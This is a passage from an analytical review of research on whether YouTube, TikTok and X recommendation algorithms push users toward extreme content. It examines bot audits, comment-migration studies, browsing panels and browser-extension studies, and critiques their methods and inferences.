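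Each bot then started from a randomly chosen training video and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. For very-right bots, the share of very-right videos was 37 per cent higher at the end of the trail than at the start, while the share of very-left videos for very-left bots stayed roughly the same.

The videos themselves became only slightly more extreme. The average slant of the very-left videos watched by very-left bots moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and that of the very-right videos watched by very-right bots moved from +0.77 to +0.79. Haroon and colleagues found no such shift for the three more moderate groups. This is weaker evidence against a rabbit hole than it looks, because they averaged only the videos in each bot's own category. If a centre bot had moved on to very-right videos, those videos would not have counted towards the centre group's average.

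They also counted recommendations to 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put in categories such as "QAnon", "Conspiracy" and "Alt-right". These "problematic" channels made up 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth, the peak. Yet 36.1 per cent of bots encountered at least one along the trail. The share ranged from 32 per cent of the left and centre bots to 40 per cent of the very-right ones.

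The small share and the large one are compatible because each bot has many chances to encounter such a channel. If a bot had a 2.2 per cent chance of encountering one at each of 20 independent steps, its chance of encountering at least one would be 1 − 0.978²⁰, or about 36 per cent. An encounter is also less significant than it might seem, because the list included socialist and religious conservative channels, as well as the "Anti-SJW" category (for critics of "social justice warriors"), in which Ledwich and Zaitsev had put Joe Rogan's podcast.

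Much of this exposure had little to do with the bots' politics. The very-right bots received 22,146 recommendations to problematic channels out of about 1.5 million, and the centre bots received 16,101 out of about 1.6 million. So training on very-right videos instead of centrist ones raised the rate by a little over 40 per cent, from about 1 per cent of recommendations.

Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their bots accepted every recommendation, that they had no data on how real users respond, and that they could not study attitudes. They suggest that exposure to such videos could influence people over time. This is plausible, but the audit is not evidence for it.

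### Which choices change the result?

Audits of the same site have reached opposite conclusions, and some of the disagreement may come from how the bots were set up. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested this in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* by changing one choice of method at a time. Their data seem to date from about 2022, since the recommended videos covered Johnny Depp and Amber Heard.

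Chandio and colleagues trained bots on 32 videos, either popular or fringe. For example, some bots watched flat-earth videos and others watched popular videos debunking them. The bots then followed recommendations for ten steps. Bots with different set-ups took each step within seconds of each other, so that breaking news would affect both set-ups. The researchers also ran identical bots side by side to measure how much recommendations vary by chance, and counted only differences larger than that.

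| Choice | Versions compared | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Seed video | Popular or fringe | Large |
| Training videos | Popular or fringe | Smaller than the seed's |
| Depth | First step or tenth | Large |
| Viewing history | Kept or cleared | Clear |
| Account | Logged in or cookies only | None detected |
| Watch time | 100, 50, 25 or 10 per cent of each video | None detected |
| Opening a video | Clicking or loading its address | None detected |

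Changing the single seed video changed the average view count of recommended videos by 1.5 million for bots trained on popular videos and by 2.9 million for bots trained on fringe ones. Changing all 32 training videos changed it by 0.8 million or 1.8 million, depending on the seed. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, and those at the tenth came from a narrower set of channels.

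Chandio and colleagues infer that YouTube gave great weight to the most recent video. In Haroon and colleagues' trails, a bot's latest videos are ones that YouTube picked and the script accepted, so a different rule for choosing the next video could lead to quite different results by the twentieth step.

The account comparison also helps clarify the dispute over Ledwich and Zaitsev. If bots with cookies get much the same recommendations as bots with accounts, the problem with the 2019 data was the missing viewing history, and logging in would not have fixed it.

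The findings of no effect are less secure than the others. Chandio and colleagues ran only about four sets of bots for each version, and some of their estimates were imprecise. When bots watched 50 rather than 25 per cent of each video, the 95 per cent interval for the effect on popularity ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so they can't exclude an effect as large as that of the training videos.

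Haroon and colleagues reported a right-wing bias on YouTube, while Ibrahim and colleagues reported a left-wing one in 2023. Chandio and colleagues point out that the two groups differed in how they maintained their accounts, how much of each video their bots watched, and how they chose seed videos. The table above suggests that the choice of seed videos is the most likely of these to matter, though nobody has shown that it explains the disagreement.

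Audit results can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025. One of these, from more than three years before, had found that following an account affected recommendations most. The 2025 paper found that watch time now mattered most, but also that measuring personalisation differently could give completely different findings.

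They then used European privacy law to obtain the data that TikTok held on the bots. The records suggested that TikTok had sometimes ignored the bots' likes and follows. The "follow" button on the website did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts. An auditor who didn't check for this could easily attribute the effects of a broken button to the algorithm.

### News read on other sites

The audits above control what a bot does on the platform. Google also collects data on visits to other websites that use its services, and its privacy policy allows it to use these data for recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, March 2026) reports preliminary results on whether such browsing changes what YouTube recommends.

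The experiment used 100 bots. YouTube shows no homepage recommendations to someone who has watched nothing, so each bot first watched one sports video and then recorded its homepage. On each of five days, the bots then visited 20 news articles and returned to YouTube. Some groups visited articles from outlets with a particular political leaning, one visited articles that fact-checkers had tagged as misinformation, and a control group visited no articles. Some bots used Chrome, which allowed tracking, and others used Brave, which blocks it.

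Chouaki and colleagues compared the titles and transcripts of recommended videos with a collection of false claims. They used cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are, with 1 being a perfect match. After the bots read the news, average similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome but did not rise in Brave.

The contrast between browsers is suggestive, but the rise is tiny, and Chouaki and colleagues do not give a margin of error or report the groups separately. A video that debunks a false claim also resembles that claim, and an accurate report on the same subject may too. Since the first recommendations followed a single sports video, the homepage may just have moved from sport towards news. The researchers have not yet analysed the political slant of the recommendations.

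If tracking has this effect, studies of real people become harder to interpret. Someone who grows interested in conspiracy theories through a friend, and reads about them on other sites, might then find more videos about them on YouTube. A researcher who had only the YouTube records could wrongly conclude that the videos caused the interest.

### Bots that judge what they see

Newer audits use language models to make bots behave more like people. Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 such accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024 (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). A model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The instructions for each account described one of 14 personas, with demographic details and political views based on US survey data.

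Accounts with the same persona could differ in the age, gender or location that X could see. In real life these go together with behaviour, so if older users get more political posts, that could be because of their age or because of what they click on. Morosini and colleagues hold behaviour fixed and estimate:

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome such as the share of political posts, π is the persona's rule for responding to posts, and s₁ and s₀ are two versions of what X can see, such as an age of 55 or 25. The visible details made little difference on average across all personas, though the effects varied between personas. X's algorithmic feed showed the bots more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did.

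Morosini and colleagues argue that any biases in the model cancel out, since both accounts in a comparison share them. The comparison is fair, but it applies only to users who follow π. If the model clicks "like" on posts that no real person with those views would like, Δ describes how X treats a kind of user who doesn't exist.

Terms such as "drift" can mislead in these audits. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) use it in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* to mean a gradual change in the proportions of videos in a feed. They ran 68 bots in September 2025 and January 2026, and each bot's assigned interest stayed the same throughout, so only the feeds could drift. A language model decided which videos matched the bot's interest, and the bot watched and liked those and skipped the rest. TikTok adapted strongly to bots interested in cooking or US politics.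 For vaccines and climate change, it tended to offer neutral videos instead of the polarising ones.

A careful audit using automated accounts can establish what a platform offered, at a particular time, to a user who behaved as the script prescribed. It can't show that anyone's preferences changed, because no person takes part. A more lifelike bot wouldn't solve this problem. Researchers could program one to like extreme videos more with each one it watched, and it might well end up watching little else, but only because they had assumed that watching such videos increases the preference for them.

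## What can long records of real viewing establish?

Bots have no preferences to shift, so evidence of a shift has to come from people. Two large studies followed real YouTube users through the late 2010s and seem to contradict each other. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues tracked users through their comments and reported that many had moved from milder to more extreme channels. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) used browsing records. They found a small far-right audience that wasn't growing, and concluded that what people watched mostly reflected their own preferences.

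### Following people through their comments

In May 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues collected 72 million comments from 349 channels. They labelled 84 of the channels as Alt-right, a movement that embraces white supremacist ideas, and 112 as Alt-lite, whose members deny being white supremacists but often flirt with the ideology. Another 85 belonged to the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. They included the other 68, media channels such as Vox and the Guardian, for comparison.

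The researchers picked out everyone who had commented only on the milder communities in a given period, and looked for Alt-right comments from the same people in later years. For people who started in 2017, the results were:

| Commented in 2017 only on | People | Found again in 2018 | Commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 | Share of those found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web | 1,251,674 | 619,501 | 74,534 | 12.0% |
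| Alt-lite | 777,106 | 352,938 | 44,017 | 12.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | 420,116 | 206,053 | 14,268 | 6.9% |
| Media channels | 696,297 | 214,600 | 7,809 | 3.6% |

About two-thirds of the people in the first row who reached Alt-right videos left only one or two comments there. Ribeiro and colleagues found that roughly 40 per cent of the people who commented on Alt-right channels in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder communities, while no more than 6 per cent had started on the media channels. Horta Ribeiro (2019), in *Comments on "Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube"*, called this very strong evidence that people had migrated, but said the paper did not explain why.

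"Migrated" is a little misleading, because someone who left 200 comments on Alt-lite videos in 2018 and one on an Alt-right video counts as having moved. The researchers also chose only people who started with no Alt-right comments, so the number could only go up. The same procedure in reverse gives even higher rates. Of the people who commented only on Alt-right channels in 2017 and reappeared in 2018, 45 per cent commented on Alt-lite channels and 54 per cent on media channels. Those channels are far bigger, so people are more likely to end up there by chance, which means the rates for the two directions aren't directly comparable.

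Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber, suggested that chance might explain the original result too, since some people wandering around YouTube at random would reach the Alt-right. Horta Ribeiro replied that in that case far more Alt-right commenters would have come from the huge media channels. This is a good argument against random wandering across the whole of YouTube, but people could still be wandering at random among similar channels. By the paper's yearly counts, Alt-right videos received about 8 per cent of the comments on the three communities' videos in 2018. Someone who left two comments at random in those proportions would have a 15 per cent chance of leaving at least one on an Alt-right video (1 − 0.92²), which is higher than the 12 per cent in the table.

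A comment shows that a person found a video and cared enough to respond, and usually that they approved of it. Ribeiro and colleagues read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticised the video. But newcomers may be more argumentative than regulars, and the check did not look at them separately. Most viewers also don't comment. Ribeiro and colleagues report nearly one comment for every five views of Alt-right channels in 2018, but their totals for that year (2.7 million comments and 106 million views) give about one for every 39.

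Timing is a bigger problem, because people may start watching a channel long before they first comment on it. Someone who joined the Alt-right commenters in 2018 could have watched the same channels without commenting since 2015, in which case their viewing did not change in 2018.

Even a real change in viewing could come from a change in what was available. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, analyse politics on the site in terms of supply and demand. In a 2019 draft, they argued that an audience for white nationalist videos already existed and switched to them once people started making them. Horta Ribeiro (2019), in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, objected that a hidden audience can't explain migration. A hidden audience can still explain it, because people with extreme tastes would have had to settle for Alt-lite videos until there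 were enough Alt-right ones. The Alt-right channels in the comment study posted 958 new videos in 2015 and 5,843 in 2018. In the odds formula w × p/q, this explanation means that p rose and w didn't change.

Munger and Phillips found that viewing of far-right videos peaked in 2017. Horta Ribeiro pointed out that YouTube had banned three of the five most-viewed Alt-right channels, so the later fall in viewing may not mean that people had lost interest.

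### Following the recommendations

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether recommendations could have led people to the Alt-right. Between May and July 2019 they repeatedly recorded what YouTube recommended to a visitor who was not logged in. They then simulated a viewer who started at a channel chosen at random, with a higher chance of starting at a popular one, and followed five recommendations in a row.

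YouTube at that time suggested related channels as well as videos. When the simulated viewer followed channel suggestions, about 4 per cent of walks that started from an Alt-lite channel reached an Alt-right channel, as did about 1.5 per cent of those that started from the Intellectual Dark Web. When it followed video recommendations, only about 0.05 per cent of walks from the Alt-lite did. Even that figure is too high, because the simulated viewer could not choose videos from channels outside the study, which made up over three-quarters of the recommended videos.

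Ribeiro and colleagues gave more weight to the channel suggestions, because those walks could leave the study's channels. But Horta Ribeiro later accepted that such suggestions do not play a big role on YouTube, so the video result seems more relevant to ordinary viewing. That result gives little support to the idea of a pipeline, but it isn't good evidence against one either. The walks had no personalisation and took place months after YouTube began to recommend less borderline content, while the comments mostly date from before that change. The paper's finding about people up to 2018 and its finding about the recommender in mid-2019 therefore can't explain each other.

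### A panel of 309,813 Americans

Hosseinmardi and colleagues avoided the problem of silent viewers by using a panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. The panel recorded the web pages that a representative sample of Americans visited on desktop computers from January 2016 to December 2019. Of these people, 309,813 opened YouTube at least once, and together they viewed videos 21.4 million times.

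The researchers took labels for 974 political channels from earlier work, including studies by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev. They reduced the labels to six categories: far left, left, centre, "anti-woke", right and far right. The anti-woke category mostly covers the Intellectual Dark Web and critics of "social justice warriors". They gave every video its channel's label, whatever the video was about.

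Each month, the researchers counted anyone who had watched at least a minute of the labelled channels as a news consumer, then used software to sort these people into six clusters by how they divided their time between the categories. The average member of each cluster spent over 90 per cent of that time on one category. These viewers were not necessarily committed, because someone who watched a single two-minute far-right clip, and nothing else political, would also be placed in the far-right cluster. The researchers got similar results for the size and growth of the audiences when they used stricter definitions.

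The far-right cluster contained about 0.05 per cent of users and shrank slightly after peaking at the end of 2016. But the share of all YouTube viewing that went to far-right videos rose from 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019. Anti-woke viewing grew faster, from 0.31 to 1.02 per cent, and its audience grew too. These percentages are small, but YouTube is very large, and the researchers estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched some far-right content in an average month.

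Anyone worried about radicalisation needs numbers like these, which bots can't provide. If the far-right audience was stable while its viewing rose, the average viewer must have watched more. Viewers' tastes may have grown stronger, but the videos may also have become longer or better, or casual viewers may have left after the 2016 election, leaving the enthusiasts. The published trends can't separate these explanations because they compare whoever was in the cluster each month. Following the same individuals over time would help.

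The trends also depend heavily on the labels. If Hosseinmardi and colleagues had counted anti-woke videos as far right, the far-right share of viewing would have risen from about 0.5 to 1.3 per cent, and the far-right audience would have grown instead of shrinking slightly. Labels matter so much partly because a few channels and videos get most of the attention, as *Pressing Play on Politics* (Munger, Bisbee and colleagues, 2025) found. When Ribeiro and colleagues collected their data, Joe Rogan's main channel, which they put in the Intellectual Dark Web, had a billion views, while the most-viewed Alt-right channel had 62 million.

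### Did the panel find less movement?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how often people changed clusters from one month to the next. In an average month, 2 per cent of the anti-woke cluster moved to the far right, compared with 4 per cent of the right and 1 per cent of the centre. A larger share of the far right, 6 per cent, moved to the anti-woke cluster. They concluded that the evidence did not support the idea that anti-woke channels are a gateway to the far right.

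However, 2 per cent a month is not obviously less than the 12 per cent a year that Ribeiro and colleagues found. If each person had an independent 2 per cent chance each month, more than 20 per cent would spend at least one of the next 12 months in the far-right cluster (1 − 0.98¹²). The real figure is probably lower, since some of the same people will have gone back and forth. The anti-woke category also leaves out the Alt-lite label, and most of the people who moved in the comment study had started with the Alt-lite alone. So the two studies disagree about the cause, but they don't clearly disagree about how much people moved.

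### Three tests for the influence of recommendations

Hosseinmardi and colleagues reasoned that if recommendations led people to watch far-right videos, people should watch more of them as a session goes on, usually reach them from another YouTube video, and watch more far-right content on YouTube than they read elsewhere.

For the first test, they divided each person's YouTube visits into sessions. A session ended after a gap of 60 minutes from a video page, or 10 minutes from any other YouTube page. In sessions of at least 20 videos, they gave each video a position from 0 (the first) to 1 (the last):

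position = (i − 1) / (M − 1)

where i is the video's place in the session and M is the number of videos. Far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. Longer sessions also contained a smaller proportion of them than shorter ones.

This is fairly good evidence against the simplest rabbit-hole story, in which someone starts with the news and is watching white nationalists three hours later. It has little bearing on slower change. Suppose far-right videos make up 5 per cent of the videos in a viewer's sessions in January and 50 per cent in June. If those videos are spread evenly within each session, the test finds no trend despite the tenfold increase. In any case, 80 per cent of sessions contained only one video, so most change would have to happen between sessions.

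An even spread of far-right viewing across the average session can also hide a minority who are being drawn in. Suppose 100 people follow a link to a far-right video and then spend the evening on music, so that each watches one more far-right video in the first half of the session than in the second. Ten others start with music and get drawn in, and each watches ten more far-right videos in the second half than in the first. The two groups cancel out, so the average session shows no difference between the halves.

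For the second test, the researchers looked at the page each person had visited immediately before a video:

| Previous page | Far right | Anti-woke | Left | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| A site other than YouTube | 41.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 40.2% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| A user's or channel's page | 6.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
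| Search | 6.4% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Other YouTube pages | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

People thus reached far-right videos from another video slightly less often than they did left-wing ones. Such figures don't quite set the upper limit that Hosseinmardi and colleagues hoped for on how many views recommendations could have caused. The homepage is full of recommendations too, and adding it raises the far-right figure to about 44 per cent. The panel also recorded time only for the tab a person was looking at, so a video that YouTube had started automatically in a background tab might appear to come from another site. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their figure for arrivals from other videos a lower bound. The other site may also have had its own recommender.

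The third test compared people's YouTube viewing with the news sites they visited. Members of the far-right and right clusters were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right sites, and members of the anti-woke cluster were 2.2 times as likely. So people who watched this material on YouTube tended to seek out similar material elsewhere, which is hard to explain if they watched it only because YouTube kept showing it to them.

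Some of this agreement may come from how the researchers filled gaps in their data. About a fifth of the videos were no longer available when they checked, including everything from InfoWars, a channel that YouTube had removed. They used software to guess the labels of most of these videos, partly from the news sites people visited just before and after and the other videos in the same session. Such guesses tend to match a person's web habits and make sessions look uniform. The software was accurate on videos whose labels the researchers knew, so the bias may well be small, but it favours their conclusion in two of the three tests.

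### Where did the preferences come from?

Even if all three results are right and people in the far-right audience really did want to watch far-right videos, YouTube could have created that preference. If a recommender had shifted someone's preferences in 2015, by 2018 that person would be looking up their favourite channels, reading far-right sites and clicking on links from them, and would no longer need the recommendations. The radicalisation hypothesis predicts strong preferences, so finding them can't refute it.

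Caleb Cain's viewing, for example, moved to the far right between late 2014 and 2016. A panel that began in January 2016 would have missed the period when his viewing changed and recorded him as having settled far-right tastes. If he had also started reading far-right sites by then, that would have counted in the off-platform comparison as evidence that his preferences, rather than recommendations, explained his viewing.

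Panel records have dates, so researchers can check whether a person visited far-right sites before or after first watching far-right videos. This order would be more informative than the overlap, but the published comparison doesn't take it into account. If the site visits came first, YouTube probably didn't start the person's interest, though it could still have strengthened it.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues did make one before-and-after comparison. They took people who had watched at least four far-right videos in a single session and matched them with similar people who had never watched more than one. After that session, the first group's far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds a day relative to the second group's, with a margin of error of 20 seconds. The researchers warn against a causal reading, because people may watch four such videos in a row when they are already becoming more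 interested. Matching on age, education, politics and earlier browsing can't remove an interest that began last week. (Later researchers have tested such bursts with bots.)

They also say that their results apply to the population and reveal little about the radicalisation of individuals or small groups. A University of Pennsylvania summary of the study says that it did observe radicalisation in individuals. The study observed some people watching more extreme videos, but nobody asked them what they believed.

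The most useful work left to do with a panel is to study individuals. Researchers could select people who did no far-right viewing or reading in their first year in the panel, find the few who later took it up, and examine what each of them did in the weeks before. This would show who changed and when, but it would still be hard to say why, because the records contain what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them. Without a record of what was offered, researchers can't distinguish a stronger taste for far-right videos from a larger supply of them. Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record what YouTube offered.

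## What does a browser extension add to viewing records?

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study installed a browser extension, a small program added to Chrome or Firefox, that logged the address and time of every page they opened. When the page was a YouTube video, the extension also saved a copy of the page, including the list of recommendations (typically 20) in the order YouTube showed them.

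Researchers can compare the list of recommendations with what the person opened next to see which ones they followed. The copy also shows whether the viewer already subscribes to the channel, because the subscribe button then reads "Subscribed". Participants had also answered surveys, so Chen and colleagues could link what people saw and watched to their attitudes.

### A small audience with strong views

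The participants came from a survey of 4,000 Americans by the polling company YouGov. Half were a nationally representative sample, a quarter had expressed high levels of resentment in an earlier survey, and a quarter used YouTube very often. In all, 1,181 people installed the extension, which ran from 21 July to 31 December 2020, with a median of 133 days per person. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

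Chen and colleagues took their channel labels from earlier researchers and watchdog groups. They labelled 322 channels "alternative", meaning that the channels try to make discredited views respectable, and 290 "extremist". The alternative list includes Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for over a fifth of the time spent on alternative videos. Stefan Molyneux's channel, where Caleb Cain started, is on the extremist list.

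Chen and colleagues found that only 15.4 per cent of participants watched any alternative video and 6.1 per cent watched any extremist one. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 4.6 per cent, so the study is weak evidence about heavy viewers in general. These people also watched a lot of other videos. Their median YouTube viewing was 16 hours a week, compared with 12 minutes for all participants.

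The researchers had scores for hostile sexism and racial resentment for 851 participants from a survey in late 2018. One of the hostile sexism questions asked whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. For an otherwise typical participant, the model predicted about 5 seconds a week of extremist videos at the lowest sexism score and 51 minutes at the highest (with an interval from 7 minutes to almost 6 hours). Racial resentment also predicted viewing on its own, but not once the model included hostile sexism. The two scores were so closely correlated (0.84) that their roles are hard to separate.

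Most of this viewing came from subscribers. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7 per cent of views of extremist videos, and the figure for alternative channels was 92.9 per cent.

The records of recommendations let us estimate w in the odds formula w × p/q. When people were watching an extremist video, 54.3 per cent of the recommendations shown beside it were for alternative or extremist videos, as were 73.8 per cent of the recommendations they followed. The odds were therefore 1.19 among the recommendations shown and 2.82 among those followed, so w was about 2.4. When people were watching an alternative video, the shares were 50.3 and 53.7 per cent, so w was only about 1.15.

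So viewers of extremist videos weren't just accepting whatever YouTube offered. The estimate is rough, because YouTube may have put extremist videos higher on the list or picked ones that suited the viewer especially well. It also covers the whole period, so it can't show whether w changed.

### Four conditions for a rabbit hole

People had argued about rabbit holes for years without defining them. Chen and colleagues set four conditions and counted how many video visits, and how many participants, still qualified as they added each one:

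| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video's channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

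A move to a more extreme type means going from a mainstream or unlabelled channel to an alternative one, or from any of these to an extremist one. Only 1.0 per cent of participants had a qualifying visit that ended at an extremist video.

The share of visits falls by a factor of about 17 from the first row to the last, but the share of participants falls by only a little over half. So most visits to these videos from recommendations were by existing fans, but about four in ten of the people who followed one of these recommendations did so at least once as newcomers. The participants column is more relevant to concerns about recruitment.

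The definition is loose in that a single click counts as a rabbit hole even if the person closes the video ten seconds later. It is strict in other ways. Someone who subscribes after their first extremist video can't qualify again by watching more of them, however many YouTube recommends. A gradual move from milder alternative channels to harsher ones doesn't count, and neither do recommendations on the homepage, because the extension copied only video pages. Chen and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

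The extension data also suggest caution about Hosseinmardi and colleagues' use of the previous page as a sign of a recommendation. Roughly a third of views of alternative and extremist videos came directly after another YouTube video, but only about one in twenty followed a recorded recommendation to them (0.17 per cent of all visits, out of the roughly 3.5 per cent that were to these videos). The extension may have missed some recommendations, but people also move between videos in other ways, such as by clicking links in a description.

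### Resentment that may already reflect YouTube

Chen and colleagues make no causal claims, because YouTube's earlier recommendations may already have affected the resentment recorded in 2018. The study could also miss rabbit holes, since those recommendations might already have led the people most likely to fall into one to subscribe by July 2020.

The researchers asked about hostile sexism and racial resentment again in 2020, and the correlations with the 2018 answers were 0.79 for hostile sexism and 0.92 for racial resentment. A correlation shows only whether people kept their positions relative to one another, so it could be perfect even if everyone had become more resentful by the same amount. People also took the second survey before the extension began recording. A third survey in January 2021 would have shown whether attitudes changed while it was recording, though not whether YouTube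 caused the change.

### Real accounts with assigned clicks

In an ordinary YouTube session, people's tastes affect the recommendations through both the history stored in their accounts and what they click on during the session. Brown and colleagues removed the second influence by telling people what to click on. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes the method and results of their 2022 working paper.

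In autumn 2020, 527 YouTube users installed a browser extension. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 25 starting videos and a rule, such as always clicking on the third recommendation. People followed the rule for 20 steps as a bot would, but logged in to their own accounts, while the extension recorded what YouTube recommended.

The researchers scored the videos' slant by looking at which of 1,230 political communities on Reddit, a discussion site, had shared them. They then trained a language model to estimate scores for other videos from their titles, tags and descriptions. The scores run from −2 (liberal) to +2 (conservative).

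By the end of the task, conservatives' recommendations were slightly more conservative than liberals'. Everyone's recommendations also moved to the right, whatever their politics, and this effect was larger. In The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022), Megan Brown said the recommendations ended up at about the position of the Wall Street Journal. Like Haroon and colleagues' bot experiment, the study could not show whether the algorithm favoured conservative videos or YouTube had more of them.

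The working paper also reports that 14 of 527 people, about 3 per cent, ended up in rabbit holes. Their recommendations had become narrow in range and more liberal or more conservative than 95 per cent of all the recommendations in the study. Because this standard is relative, some recommendations will always be in the outer 5 per cent, even on a site with no extremists. In the interview, Brown pointed out that 3 per cent of all YouTube users would be a very large number of people. But the participants did not choose their own clicks, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people would end up in rabbit holes by themselves. It also does not confirm the 3.0 per cent in Chen and colleagues' last row, which is the share of people who freely clicked on a particular kind of recommendation at least once over several months.

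The version published in 2026 covers 1,639 users and adds a comparison between people randomly assigned to follow fixed rules when clicking and people who could click on whatever interested them most. The researchers' centre reports in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026) that Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people, but only when they chose their own videos. In 2022 the researchers wrote that the algorithm pushes users into mild echo chambers, but they now attribute the echo chambers mainly to users' behaviour.

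Random assignment makes this good evidence that choices within a session matter, but it is weaker evidence that the stored history doesn't. The researchers found that YouTube gave most weight to the current video and the two most recent ones. Because clicks were assigned, those videos were unrelated to the person's politics, so older history had little chance to affect the recommendations. Older history might matter more on the homepage, where there is no current video. The study covers only one session per person, so it can't show what months of recommendations do to the history itself.

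The same researchers did find that people's accounts affected recommendations on one narrow subject. In *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022), they analysed data from 361 people who took part between 29 October and 8 December 2020, again with assigned clicks. YouTube recommended about eight more videos about election fraud to the people most sceptical of the presidential election than to the least sceptical, out of roughly 410 recommendations each.

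Since the clicks followed a rule, the difference must have come from something YouTube already knew about these people. The main analysis did not account for subscriptions, so sceptics may already have subscribed to channels that began covering fraud that autumn. In that case, the supply of such videos would have changed, but not the sceptics' tastes or YouTube's treatment of them. Bisbee and colleagues asked about people's beliefs only once, so the study can't show whether the videos made anyone more sceptical.

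### Feeds that conflict with their users' values

Researchers can also use an extension to compare what a platform promotes with what its users say they care about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this for 715 American users of X, whose feeds they collected in September and October 2024. They published the results in August 2026 in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

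Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. The extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. A language model rated which values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate how much a given value raised or lowered a followed account's chances of getting a post into "For You".

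The algorithm promoted posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society. It demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for other people or for nature. To compare this with what users wanted, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by how much each person cared about them and by how much the algorithm promoted them. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other:

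| Compared with the person's own values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | +0.30 |
| What the algorithm promoted, all users | −0.15 |
| What the algorithm promoted, Democrats | −0.23 |
| What the algorithm promoted, Republicans | −0.04 |

So people followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm selected slightly against those values, mostly for Democrats. A second round of the study found a similar gap between the parties, with −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

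Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the gap. The posts people liked and reposted tended to fit their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), presumably because people sometimes reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Democrats who argue with conservative posts may therefore be causing X to show them more of these posts.

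The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis covered 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only 6.8 per cent of such actions were replies, which suggests about 65 replies. The researchers say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein told 404 Media that X might also simply have more right-wing content. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts were far more common than replies and matched people's values.

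Epstein and colleagues compared people's feeds with their values at one point in time, so a mismatch between the two, whatever its cause, doesn't show that the values changed. A Democrat who ranks caring first and tradition last, and whose feed is full of tradition, may have held the same values since before joining X. The feed may also have made them a little more traditional, or annoyed them into caring about tradition even less. The same correlation would fit all three possibilities.

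If a feed pulled its users' values towards what it promotes, the mismatch would shrink. A perfect match would be just as hard to interpret, because the recommender could be serving people's values or could have replaced them.

The study is more useful as a warning about measurement, because it shows that people can engage with posts they wouldn't say they value. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found something similar when the site was still called Twitter. Users only slightly preferred the tweets in their algorithmic feed to those in a chronological one, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected.

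### Who installs an extension, and what they do on their phones

All these studies depend on people being willing to let researchers watch them browse. Chen and colleagues got 39 per cent of their nationally representative sample to install the extension, but only 10 per cent of the group they most needed, people recruited for their high resentment. Some of those who didn't install it had unsupported browsers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

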